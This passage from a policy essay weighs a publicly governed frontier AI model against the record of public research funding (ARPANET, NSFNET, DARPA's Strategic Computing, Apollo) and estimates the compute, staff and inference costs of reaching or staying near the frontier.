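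DARPA-funded teams at Berkeley and Stanford used the service to develop processors with small sets of simple instructions. Companies such as Sun Microsystems and MIPS later sold processors based on this approach. Stanford research in the same programme led to the graphics company Silicon Graphics. Industry might have reached similar designs without DARPA, since IBM had built an experimental processor of this kind in the 1970s, but DARPA and NSF clearly let many more people try out ideas in silicon.

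Unlike NSFNET, which was privatized, MOSIS remained at the university for decades, and it took on paying commercial customers. It could last because it cost little to run and brought business to the chip factories instead of competing with them.

### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

Public funding has a much more mixed record in AI. Today's models are neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units. In the late 1950s the US Navy paid Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory to develop the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify simple images. ARPA put far more money into a rival approach, symbolic AI, in which programs reason with explicit rules and symbols. Most of that money went to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In a 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that simple perceptrons could not learn certain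 basic patterns. Interest in neural networks and funding for them fell sharply, though historians disagree about how much the book contributed.

Public funders also cut back on other kinds of AI. In 1966 a National Research Council committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most federal funding for it soon ended. A 1969 law barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct link to a military purpose. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme on speech understanding. One of its systems, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, could recognise about 1,000 words, but DARPA did not fund the planned next stage. In Britain, a critical government-commissioned report by the mathematician James Lighthill led to deep cuts in AI funding in 1973.

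Neural network research recovered with support from several sources. In 1986, with money from the Navy and a private foundation, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on training networks with several layers. Hinton moved to the University of Toronto the next year, partly because he disliked American military funding, and Canadian public money supported his work while the field was unfashionable. Companies also helped, including Bell Labs, which employed Yann LeCun while he developed networks that could read handwritten digits.

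In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, using two graphics chips made for video games. Google bought their small company within months. The contest relied on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures from a project led by Fei-Fei Li. She has said that the federal agencies she first approached about it turned her down.

Reinforcement learning has a similar but smoother history. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed much of its foundation at the University of Massachusetts from the late 1970s. The US Air Force funded the early work, and NSF supported it later. Sutton continued his research in Canada with support from the province of Alberta. DeepMind, founded in London with private money, later combined reinforcement learning with neural networks to play video games and Go.

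Public agencies deserve considerable credit for keeping neural network research alive, but no agency had a plan that led to today's models. ARPA, the richest funder, favoured a different approach for many years. Neural networks survived because researchers turned down by one funder could go to another, such as the Navy, a foundation or a Canadian agency. A country with one public laboratory and one research plan might well have dropped them.

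### The pattern, and whether NSFNET breaks it

| Case | Who paid | Who built it | Who ran it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET | ARPA | BBN and university researchers | ARPA, then the Defense Communications Agency | The government closed it once NSFNET had made it obsolete |
| NSFNET | NSF, with help from Michigan, IBM and MCI | Merit, IBM and MCI | Merit and then ANS, under NSF's oversight | Commercial backbones replaced it in 1995 |
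| MOSIS | DARPA and NSF, later also paying users | A university institute | The same institute | The service stayed there; companies sold products based on some of the designs |
| Neural networks and reinforcement learning | US military agencies, NSF, Canadian public bodies, foundations and companies | University and company researchers | No public service | Companies turned the methods into products |

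In most of these cases, the government paid for research and a working prototype, served as the first customer or gathered the first users, and left the mature product to companies. Later National Academies studies found the same sequence across much of computing. *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012) and a 2020 successor include a chart, called "tire tracks" for its parallel lines, that follows university research, company research and products in fields from networking to robotics. Many of the ideas took 15 years or more to grow from early research into a billion-dollar industry. The lines cross repeatedly because people and ideas moved in both directions between universities and companies.

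The division of labour between the agencies also mattered. DARPA could take a risk on packet switching because a program manager did not need to persuade a committee of sceptics. NSF's mission covered all of science and education, so it could spread the result across the country. The National Research Council concludes that both styles were necessary, and doubts whether a more cautious agency than DARPA could have produced the same technology.

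NSFNET is the best precedent for a publicly governed model because NSF did much more than pay for a prototype. For seven years its network was the leading one of its kind, and the partners raised its speed twice as demand grew, which shows that a public programme need not be obsolete before it is finished. NSF also chose the technical standard, decided which sites to connect and set the rules on who could use the backbone and for what. This control comes close to the definition of public governance used here.

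But NSF led when it had few competitors. Mark Knopper, who managed engineering at Merit, told Frazer that "there was no other backbone," and he thought this forced the partners to keep improving the network. IBM and MCI did much of the engineering and accepted low payments because they wanted to learn a new business. The users were researchers and students, whom NSF already had a duty to serve, and campuses paid many of the costs. Once companies could sell the same service to everyone, NSF considered its work done. NSFNET shows that a public agency can govern a leading technology while the market is young, but not that one can keep up with established commercial rivals, because NSF chose not to try.

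The handover also shows how quickly public control can end. NSF could restrict traffic on the backbone only because it was paying for it, and it lost that power when it stopped. The open standard it required, TCP/IP, lasted much longer. Because NSF chose a standard that no company owned, it was hard for any one firm to shut others out of the equipment market, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary group that anyone can join, still maintains the standard. If NSF had also required competing networks to connect, that duty might have lasted too. A government that expects to pass a publicly funded model to a company should write lasting conditions, such as open weights or access for auditors, into the first agreement, because it will have much less bargaining power later.

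## Whether the historical record carries over to frontier AI

ARPANET, NSFNET and neural networks are well known because they worked. Judging the returns on public research also requires counting the projects that failed and estimating what companies would have done without government money. Economists have tried to do this in several ways, and most find very high returns. But those returns come from many projects in many fields, and building one expensive product in competition with rich companies is rather different.

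### Measuring the return on public research

*Government-Funded Research Increasingly Fuels Innovation* (Fleming, Greene and colleagues, 2019) examined every US patent granted to American inventors since 1926 to see which relied on federal research. It counted a patent if the government owned it, if its inventors acknowledged federal support, or if it cited a patent or scientific paper that acknowledged such support. The share of patents relying on federal research peaked at 30.0% in 2011 and was 28.2% in 2017. Start-ups backed by venture capital relied on federal research more than companies in general did.

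An inventor can cite a paper without having needed it, and somebody else might have paid for the same research. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate what inventors would have patented without federal support. Their study also leaves out trade secrets, a serious gap for AI because the leading companies keep many of their training methods secret.

To find out whether public money adds to private research or replaces it, economists need changes in public funding that are unrelated to an industry's prospects. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) uses defence research, which governments often raise or cut for military and political reasons. It covers industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and individual firms in France. An earlier version of the paper estimated that 10% more government-funded research led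 companies to increase their own research spending by 5% to 6%. Productivity also rose, and companies in the same industry abroad increased their research.

This method assumes that defence money affects companies only through research. A government that pays for research on a new aircraft may well buy the aircraft later, so some of the extra private spending could be a response to expected sales. If the estimate is right and AI companies behave the same way, public research money would lead them to spend more. That would be good for innovation, but a public laboratory would then have further to go to catch up.

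Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied how federal research funding affected productivity across the American economy between 1948 and 2021. They classified the reasons for every significant change in the research money Congress gave to five agencies, including NSF and the Defense Department, to isolate changes that the economy had not caused. When a change in nondefence funding raised the government's stock of research by 1%, business productivity was eventually about 0.2% higher, with the clearest effects after 8 to 15 years. Some of this gain was indirect, because states and cities also built more schools, roads and other infrastructure.

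After allowing for the infrastructure, Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return on nondefence research at 140% to 210%. A rough calculation shows why the figure is so high. They estimate that 1% more nondefence research capital raises output by about 0.06%. This capital averaged 3.9% of GDP, so 1% of it was 0.039% of GDP. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives about 1.5, so each extra dollar of research capital added around $1.50 to output every year.

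Even if the true return were half as large, it would be excellent. But the estimate is uncertain because many other things can affect productivity over a ten-year lag. Most of the extra money in these episodes went to NASA, followed by the National Institutes of Health, so the result reflects space and medicine much more than computing.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign that defence research produced a lasting gain in productivity within 15 years, whereas Moretti and colleagues report gains. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that secrecy may limit the benefits to civilians, and note that increases in defence research mostly pay for development and product improvement. DARPA's work is more exploratory, and neither study measures its effect separately. The statistical case for public research is therefore stronger for agencies like NSF than for DARPA, even though DARPA's successes are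 more famous.

During the Second World War, the US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development ran a large research programme with a definite mission, paying universities and companies to work on radar, penicillin and much else. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat compared places and fields of technology that received more of this money with those that received less. According to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, a summary of their study, the programme led to a surge in wartime patents and helped create centres of innovation that kept producing discoveries and jobs after the war. However, officials favoured strong laboratories, and some of these would have flourished without the money. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat also caution against generalising from the war to other settings.

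The cleanest comparison comes from the US Air Force, which gives small companies research awards through two kinds of competition. In the conventional kind, officials specify what they want, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In the open kind, added in 2018, companies propose any technology they think the Air Force might need. Evaluators rank the proposals, and the Air Force funds those above a cutoff. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares companies just above the cutoff with those just below it, which should otherwise be similar. Its main sample is 2,283 companies that had not won such an award before.

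Winning an open award raised a company's chance of getting a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points and its chance of raising venture capital by 12 points. Winning a conventional award did neither, but it did make the company more likely to win another award of the same type. The study covers small awards to small companies, and venture capital is an imperfect sign of useful technology. Still, the results are a reason for caution about commissioning a frontier model, because officials would specify the product in advance, as they do for conventional awards. Howell and colleagues also cite research suggesting that open competitions suit modular technologies, which different teams can develop separately. Data sets, safety tools and applications are more modular than a training run.

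Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that a careful study of one programme may not represent public research as a whole. Newer work has helped by reaching similar conclusions with different methods. Fieldhouse and Mertens describe a 2024 paper by Dyèvre, who linked patents to company accounts and concluded that the decline in public research explains about a third of the postwar slowdown in American productivity growth. They also cite a 2023 paper by Babina and colleagues, who found that cuts in federal grants to university researchers led to fewer high-tech start-ups and publications. These findings are a good reason to oppose the proposed NSF cuts, whatever one thinks of a public model.

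None of these economists compared a public agency with companies making the same product. A high average return across thousands of projects also doesn't rule out a total loss on any one of them. Fleming and colleagues found that companies have accounted for most of the growth since the 1970s in patents that rely on federal research. Public research has mostly produced returns by helping private firms make better products, whereas a public frontier laboratory would have to compete with those firms.

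### DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA has already tried to build general machine intelligence. From 1983 to 1993 it spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was meant to produce machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is the fullest account. DARPA commissioned it but withdrew funding before it was finished.

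The two men who started the programme disagreed about how to run it. Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund better chips, computers and AI software together and see what they made possible. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed that Congress would fund only something with a clear military use and a timetable, and he got the money by promising three applications.

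The most successful was Battle Management, a set of planning tools for the Navy. Developers installed a test system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data officers were using. By 1987 it could cut the time for some tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

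The Pilot's Associate was meant to help Air Force pilots plan missions and respond to threats. It combined five expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In a 1988 demonstration, it took three hours to work through a 30-minute flight. This caused little concern because faster computers were on the way. But the expert systems also sometimes gave conflicting advice, and they couldn't recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where the aircraft would end up. The project ended in the early 1990s without a working product.

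The third application, the Autonomous Land Vehicle, was a robot scout for the Army, which saw no pressing need for one and didn't help pay for its early development. Clinton Kelly of DARPA asked experienced vision researchers what the vehicle could achieve, thought their answers too cautious, and raised their estimates by about 20%. The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised. Researchers never found a reliable way to turn the camera's data into a coherent picture of the road and its surroundings, and DARPA cancelled the vehicle.

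Kahn had been right that technology would determine which applications were possible. The expert systems worked for particular jobs, but nobody managed to turn them into the general reasoning software that the plan required. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 set the programme back further. By the end of the decade, DARPA was shifting it towards very fast computers for science, and it ended quietly in June 1993.

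Strategic Computing also suffered from the short managers' terms that usually serve DARPA well. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whom DARPA had hired to carry out the plan, left within months of each other in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted long. A new manager can easily drop a weak project when other projects don't depend on it. But Strategic Computing's chips, computers and software had to work together, so each change of direction disrupted work that other teams relied on.

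Much of the technology outlived the programme. Its speech recognition and language projects met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. DARPA also helped prove that massively parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors, could be useful, although they were hard to program. Roland and Shiman report a claim that one logistics tool, DART, was valuable enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all the programme's AI spending. They consider the money about as well spent as in any government research programme, and better than in most. But they say the programme failed at its main goal because it never integrated its parts.

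A public laboratory would have much less to invent than Strategic Computing did. In 1983 nobody knew how to build a general-purpose AI system, and some of the methods the program chose were wrong. Today several companies have working methods, and developers of open-weight models have published some of theirs. However, the laboratory would face rivals that were already ahead.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

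Strategic Computing was partly a response to Japan's "fifth generation" computer project, which the Ministry of International Trade and Industry began in 1982. The ten-year project aimed to build computers that used many processors at once to reason by logical inference. It spent ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993).

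The project produced working machines, but Tech Monitor reported when the project closed that most of the participating companies had built only single prototypes and never put them into production. The government decided to give the software away, but it would have been of little use until someone paid to convert it for ordinary computers. According to a 1992 New York Times report, reproduced by San José State University, the project missed many of its goals and did not produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said critics had once called it too reckless and were now complaining that it had failed to achieve such grand goals.

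Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that critics judged the project by the wrong standard, because its purpose was basic research to benefit the international community and never to make Japanese industry more competitive. On that view, unsold machines don't count against it. This is a reasonable defence of a research project, but it wouldn't work for a public model, which has to be good enough for people to use.

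The project had committed to logic programming for a decade, but the most capable AI eventually came from neural networks. DARPA made a similar but smaller mistake when it bought specialised machines for AI programs just as researchers were switching to ordinary workstations. Such mistakes do less damage when the money is spread among several funders, as it was for neural networks.

### Where the ARPA model fits AI

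*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, 2019) sets out the conditions in which DARPA's methods work best. The agency needs freedom from ordinary administrative rules, and its program managers need real authority over their projects. The research should serve a definite mission, and the technology should be at an early stage. The existing system of universities and companies should also be failing to develop the technology properly.

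They use "early stage" to mean the bottom of an S-curve. A new technology often improves slowly while researchers work out the basics, then quickly, and then slowly again as it approaches its limits. At the bottom of the curve, a few million dollars can be enough to find out whether an idea is worth pursuing, and companies may be reluctant to invest because any profit is far off.

AI is uncertain enough to suit DARPA. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they understand little of how it works inside. Research on some questions, such as how to verify that a very capable model is under control, is still at an early stage, as is work on alternatives to the way companies now build models. AI Forge, the programme on understanding and controlling AI that DARPA runs with NSF, therefore meets the conditions well.

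Training another general-purpose model does not fit the pattern of publicly funding early-stage ideas that companies neglect. The main method is well past the early stage, and it is hard to argue that companies are neglecting it when Anthropic alone spent more on computing and infrastructure in one quarter than Congress gave NSF for all of fiscal year 2026. Advocates of a public option can still argue that the market neglects accountability to the public, but that is a failure in how companies govern models, and a program manager's skill at finding neglected technical ideas is of no special use in correcting it.

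A public model's mission is also less definite than it looks. The Navy told developers exactly what its planners needed and tested the results every day, whereas the Army had little interest in the robot scout. A public model would have millions of users with different needs and no single customer to decide between them. It could start with a single customer, such as a veterans' agency, but that customer might not need a frontier model.

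DARPA's tolerance for failure would also be hard to carry over to frontier AI. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85% of its attempts fail. If an agency funds 20 unrelated projects, each with a 15% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.85^20, or about 4%, so at least one will almost certainly succeed. If it spends the whole budget on a single project with the same odds, it has an 85% chance of ending up with nothing. A frontier training run is much less risky than that, because companies have done many of them, but a program manager with only one run under way can't move the money to a better one.

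DARPA doesn't run what it builds for long, as with ARPANET. It could sensibly pay for experiments that a public laboratory might use, but another institution would have to run that laboratory and keep its models in service.

### Apollo and the Manhattan Project

The US Manhattan Project and Apollo program show that a government can manage a large, difficult technical project on a deadline. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years, and Apollo landed people on the moon in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy set the goal.

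The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had far more money than Strategic Computing, DARPA's AI programme. In a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, Deborah Stine put the Manhattan Project's cost at $22 billion over five years and Apollo's at $98 billion over 14 years, in 2008 dollars. Each took about 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year. Strategic Computing averaged $100 million a year, which was around 0.002% of GDP in the late 1980s, or about 1/200 of that share. The American economy now produces more than $30 trillion a year, so 0.4% would be at least $120 billion. That is about nine times the 2026 budgets of NSF and DARPA combined, and about three times Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which was running at nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter.

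Money on this scale also lets a government try several uncertain approaches at once. Roland and Shiman think Apollo was manageable because its components were "in hand or within reach", unlike those of Strategic Computing. The Manhattan Project's leaders, by contrast, didn't know which way of making bomb material would work, so they paid for several. A public laboratory with a similar budget could afford failed training runs and competing designs, while one with an ordinary research budget would have to choose a single approach.

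Neither project had a commercial rival, however, so engineers who wanted to work on atomic bombs or moon landings had to work for the government or its contractors. The Soviet Union was a rival in space, but it didn't compete with NASA for staff or customers. A public AI laboratory would compete with companies for engineers, chips and users, and even a technically successful model could attract few users.

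Apollo also had a goal that could be completed. Congress cut NASA's research funding after the moon landing, as Fieldhouse and Mertens note, but the cuts didn't undo the landing. A public laboratory would have to keep replacing its models, so it would need a frontier developer's budget every year, with no single event like the moon landing to keep voters interested.

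## What it costs to reach the frontier and stay there

People often mean different things by the cost of a frontier model. Schneier and Sanders's 2023 figure of more than $100 million covers the computing for one training run. The $50 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026 covers everything the company runs, including failed experiments and answers to users. A public laboratory would pay something in between, depending on which parts of the work it could skip.

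### The final training run

The final training run is the computation that produces the model a developer releases. Epoch AI estimates its cost with a short formula, which Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, apply to three companies:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

"Operations" means the number of arithmetic steps in the run, and chip speed is the most steps a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

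Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. Nvidia's H800 chip can do 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 2.97 × 10^14 at 30% utilisation. At that speed, the run takes about 94 million chip-hours, which would cost about $190 million at $2 per chip-hour. A cluster of 50,000 such chips would finish it in 78 days.

This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Denain and Wu use utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour, which would put the cost of the same run between $120 million and $560 million. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because the model has to generate many answers to learn from, and chips are less efficient at generating them. If reinforcement learning took up a fifth of the operations at 10% utilisation, the $190 million run would cost about $260 million.

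Renting chips can also cost more than owning them. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated the cost of training 45 models. Their estimates were about twice as high, on average, when based on cloud rental prices as when based on the depreciation of owned hardware plus electricity. A government that owned its chips might therefore pay less for each training run, though it would first have to buy them.

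### Experiments, staff and users

The final training run is a small part of the work. Before starting it, developers test ideas on models of several sizes, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, compared with 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. If a public laboratory divided its spending in the same way, the $190 million run would imply total R&D compute spending of about $0.8 billion at MiniMax's share, $1.6 billion at Z.ai's and $1.9 billion at OpenAI's.

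All three percentages are uncertain. The OpenAI figure relies on press reports of documents the company showed investors before the year ended, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI had spread some of its research costs across years. MiniMax's share is high partly because of a video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Leaving the video models out of the final runs lowers the share to about 12%. The percentages also cover all the models each company released in about a year, so a laboratory that made only one model could probably skip some of the experiments.

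Staff are the next largest expense. For four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues attribute 29% to 49% of the development cost to research staff, including equity, and only 2% to 6% to energy. More recent figures suggest that compute has remained the main cost. It made up 57% to 70% of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates reproduced by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). The rest covers salaries, data, offices and other expenses. If compute costs $0.8 billion to $1.9 billion, these proportions imply total spending of about $1.2 billion to $3.3 billion.

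That total excludes the cost of running a service for the public. OpenAI's compute budget for 2025 was about $17 billion, roughly a third of its $50 billion budget for 2026, and it split its computing about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It had around a billion users, so inference cost about $8 per user that year. If half of the 2026 budget also goes to inference, the cost is nearer $25 per user. At those rates, a public service with 34 million users, a tenth of the American population, would cost about $0.3 billion to $0.9 billion a year. The cost could easily be higher if most users ran long programming tasks. A laboratory that only published its weights would avoid this expense because others would run the model.

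### What the leaders spend

The leading companies spend far more than the cost of a few training runs. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H800. With that capacity, OpenAI could in principle have completed the 10^26-operation run in a little over two days. OpenAI and its rivals use most of their capacity for other things.

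Anthropic's spending on compute has risen from $433 million in 2023 to close to $40 billion a year now. You calculates that it is growing fourfold each year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before its planned public share sale, gives an unusually clear view of where the money goes. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. Downing also counts $800 billion in contracts for chips.

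Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). About half of that $9.9 billion was for capacity on short-term contracts, which cost considerably more than similar capacity bought for several years, according to a Chinese news item, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (钛媒体, 2026). A public laboratory with a reliable budget could avoid such prices, but one that depended on annual appropriations from Congress might often have to pay them.

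Building a data centre is expensive too. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If everything in it lasted five years, construction and operation would together cost about $8.5 billion a year, almost exactly NSF's budget for 2026. Some parts, such as the building, should last longer, but the chips lose value quickly.

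| Item | Cost | Compared with NSF's $8.75 billion for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Final run of 10^26 operations | $0.19 billion | 2% |
| The same run with its experiments | $0.8–1.9 billion | 9–22% |
| DARPA's whole 2026 budget | $4.3 billion | 49% |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | 113% |
| One-gigawatt data centre, construction only | $38 billion | 4.3 times |
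| OpenAI's planned compute for 2026 | $50 billion | 5.7 times |

NSF or DARPA could pay for the final run alone without much trouble, though it would cost about six times what Congress gave the NAIRR pilot for 2026 and as much as eleven average DARPA programmes. The experiments would be harder to afford, because R&D compute for one model would cost $0.8 billion to $1.9 billion. NSF's entire computer science directorate had $989 million in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. DARPA would have to give up between a fifth and nearly half of its other work. Neither agency could match OpenAI, whose planned compute spending is almost four times their combined budgets.

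Congress could give science agencies more. It authorised $17.8 billion for NSF for 2026, about $9 billion more than the agency received. An authorisation is only permission to spend, and the gap shows that a long-term promise to a science agency may have little effect on its annual budget. But the authorisation suggests that a few billion dollars a year for a public model is within the range lawmakers have been willing to consider for research.

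The largest laboratories plan infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits, but Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that a lack of financing is unlikely to stop their spending from growing in the near term.

### Why catching up may be cheap

Leading labs spend most of their research money on finding out what works. A lab that starts later can learn much of this from papers, rumours, or just knowing that something is possible. It can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu point out that such a lab could reproduce a leader's results for a fraction of the original cost.

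If they are right, followers should be able to spend less on experiments and put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic says MiniMax also collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. A public laboratory would also be less free to copy, because a government agency could hardly take millions of answers from an American company's model without permission.

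Still, MiniMax spent only $141 million on R&D compute over one year and Z.ai only $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. (Z.ai's figure excludes the use of its own hardware.) Their models were not at the frontier, but many advocates of a public option aren't asking for a frontier model.

Training methods also keep improving. In December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and he credited this kind of algorithmic progress. IT之家's news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) cites Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, as saying that some of these models advanced the frontier and some took far fewer operations. At the prices used above, many of the best models of 2026 therefore had final training runs that cost less than $190 million.

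The disclosure surprised people who follow the subject. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) had projected ten models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. That possibility is encouraging for a public laboratory with a limited budget.

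Researchers disagree about how quickly the cost of catching up falls. A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of ability, it measures how fast the record for the least compute used to reach that level fell. It finds a 16-fold to 60-fold fall per year, depending on how the levels are averaged.

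The MIRI post predicts a factor of about 20 for the coming year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. A threefold improvement would let a follower match the $190 million run a year later for $62 million, and a twentyfold one for about $9 million. But across the post's 80% range, the cost could be anywhere from $1 million to $94 million, so the estimate is little help in planning a budget, except to show that waiting lowers the cost.

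Reinforcement learning offers another saving. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, well above GPT-4.5's 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Test settings varied somewhat, so small differences in score mean little. A public laboratory could still take the weights of a good open model, put its effort into post-training and avoid much of the cost of pretraining. But it would have no say over the data the original developer used, one of the things Schneier and Sanders want the public to decide.

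### Why staying close is not

Anthropic's compute figures are low partly because it uses methods it doesn't publish. McCandlish says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A public laboratory using published methods might well need several times as many operations to train an equally good model, so it can't simply adopt 10^26 as its target.

The 20-fold and 60-fold estimates may also be too high for this purpose. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the result depends largely on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people think their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. Without those two, the reader expects the result to be close to older estimates. The criticism seems fair, and it matters more if the target is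 a model from a company like Anthropic, which has already removed much of the waste from its methods.

Some improvements are also hard to find with a small budget, often because they do little in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a method makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Researchers who could afford only the small run might reasonably discard the method. To discover it themselves, they would need something like a leading lab's experiment budget.

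Research compute matters even to a laboratory with excellent staff. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of progress in AI software as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by both people and AI. In this model, a laboratory with as much labour as a leader but a tenth of its research compute would progress at about 35% of the leader's speed (0.1^0.45). The exponents are an assumption, and the model leaves out copying, so it describes a laboratory that has to make its own discoveries. McCandlish credits algorithms with many of the recent gains but also says that compute remains an important foundation for AI research.

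Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 to 2024. Suppose this continues and efficiency improves threefold a year. Last year's best model cost 1/2.4 as much to train as this year's, and a follower can now reproduce it with a third of the compute. Staying exactly a year behind would therefore cost 1/7.2 as much as the leader's current run, but the follower's cost would still grow 2.4 times a year. If the leader's run cost $560 million today, the follower would pay about $78 million this year, $190 million next year and $450 million the year after.

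Kaplan's disclosure is some evidence that this growth has slowed, at least at Anthropic. But he was describing most of the company's models in 2026, so the strongest may have used more. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, which is the $560 million run in the example, and that Anthropic's next and larger model will take about 1.5 × 10^27. At the same prices, that model's final run would cost $2.8 billion. These are an outsider's guesses, and newer chips should lower the price of each operation.

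A company can stay fairly close to the leaders with much less compute than the largest of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Epoch AI's index of capabilities. On the paper's original scale, the ten best models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 points of each other. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 points a year, so the gap among them was equivalent to less than five months of progress. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, now SpaceXAI, had only about a third of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. Even so, renting xAI's capacity at $2 per chip-hour would cost almost $11 billion a year, more than NSF's whole budget.

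### Three aims and what each would cost

The estimates below combine these figures at 2026 prices. They assume that the lab rents its compute and that compute makes up 57% to 70% of its spending excluding inference, or 70% at the leaders' scale. The low estimate for parity starts from about $25 billion a year of R&D compute. That is half of OpenAI's planned budget, and close to what Anthropic would spend in a year if 60% of its third-quarter bill went on R&D.

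| Aim | Annual cost | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One model, some months behind the leaders at release | $0.5–3.3 billion, for one year | A final run of 10^26 operations. At the low end, the laboratory learns so much from others that its experiments cost no more than the run; at the high end, the run is 10% of R&D compute, as at OpenAI. Others pay to run the released weights. |
| A new model each year, never more than a year behind | $1.5–11 billion, rising if the leaders' runs keep growing | A run of 10^26 operations that takes 23% of R&D compute at the low end, and one of 3 × 10^26 that takes 10% at the high end. Includes a public service for 34 million people at $8–25 each. |
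| Parity with the leaders | $35–70 billion, rising three- to fourfold a year if their spending continues to grow as it has | The low end matches a leader's R&D compute and adds staff and other costs, but only a small public service. The high end matches all of OpenAI's planned compute, including inference on a similar scale. |

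## Whether a public body could get the chips and the people

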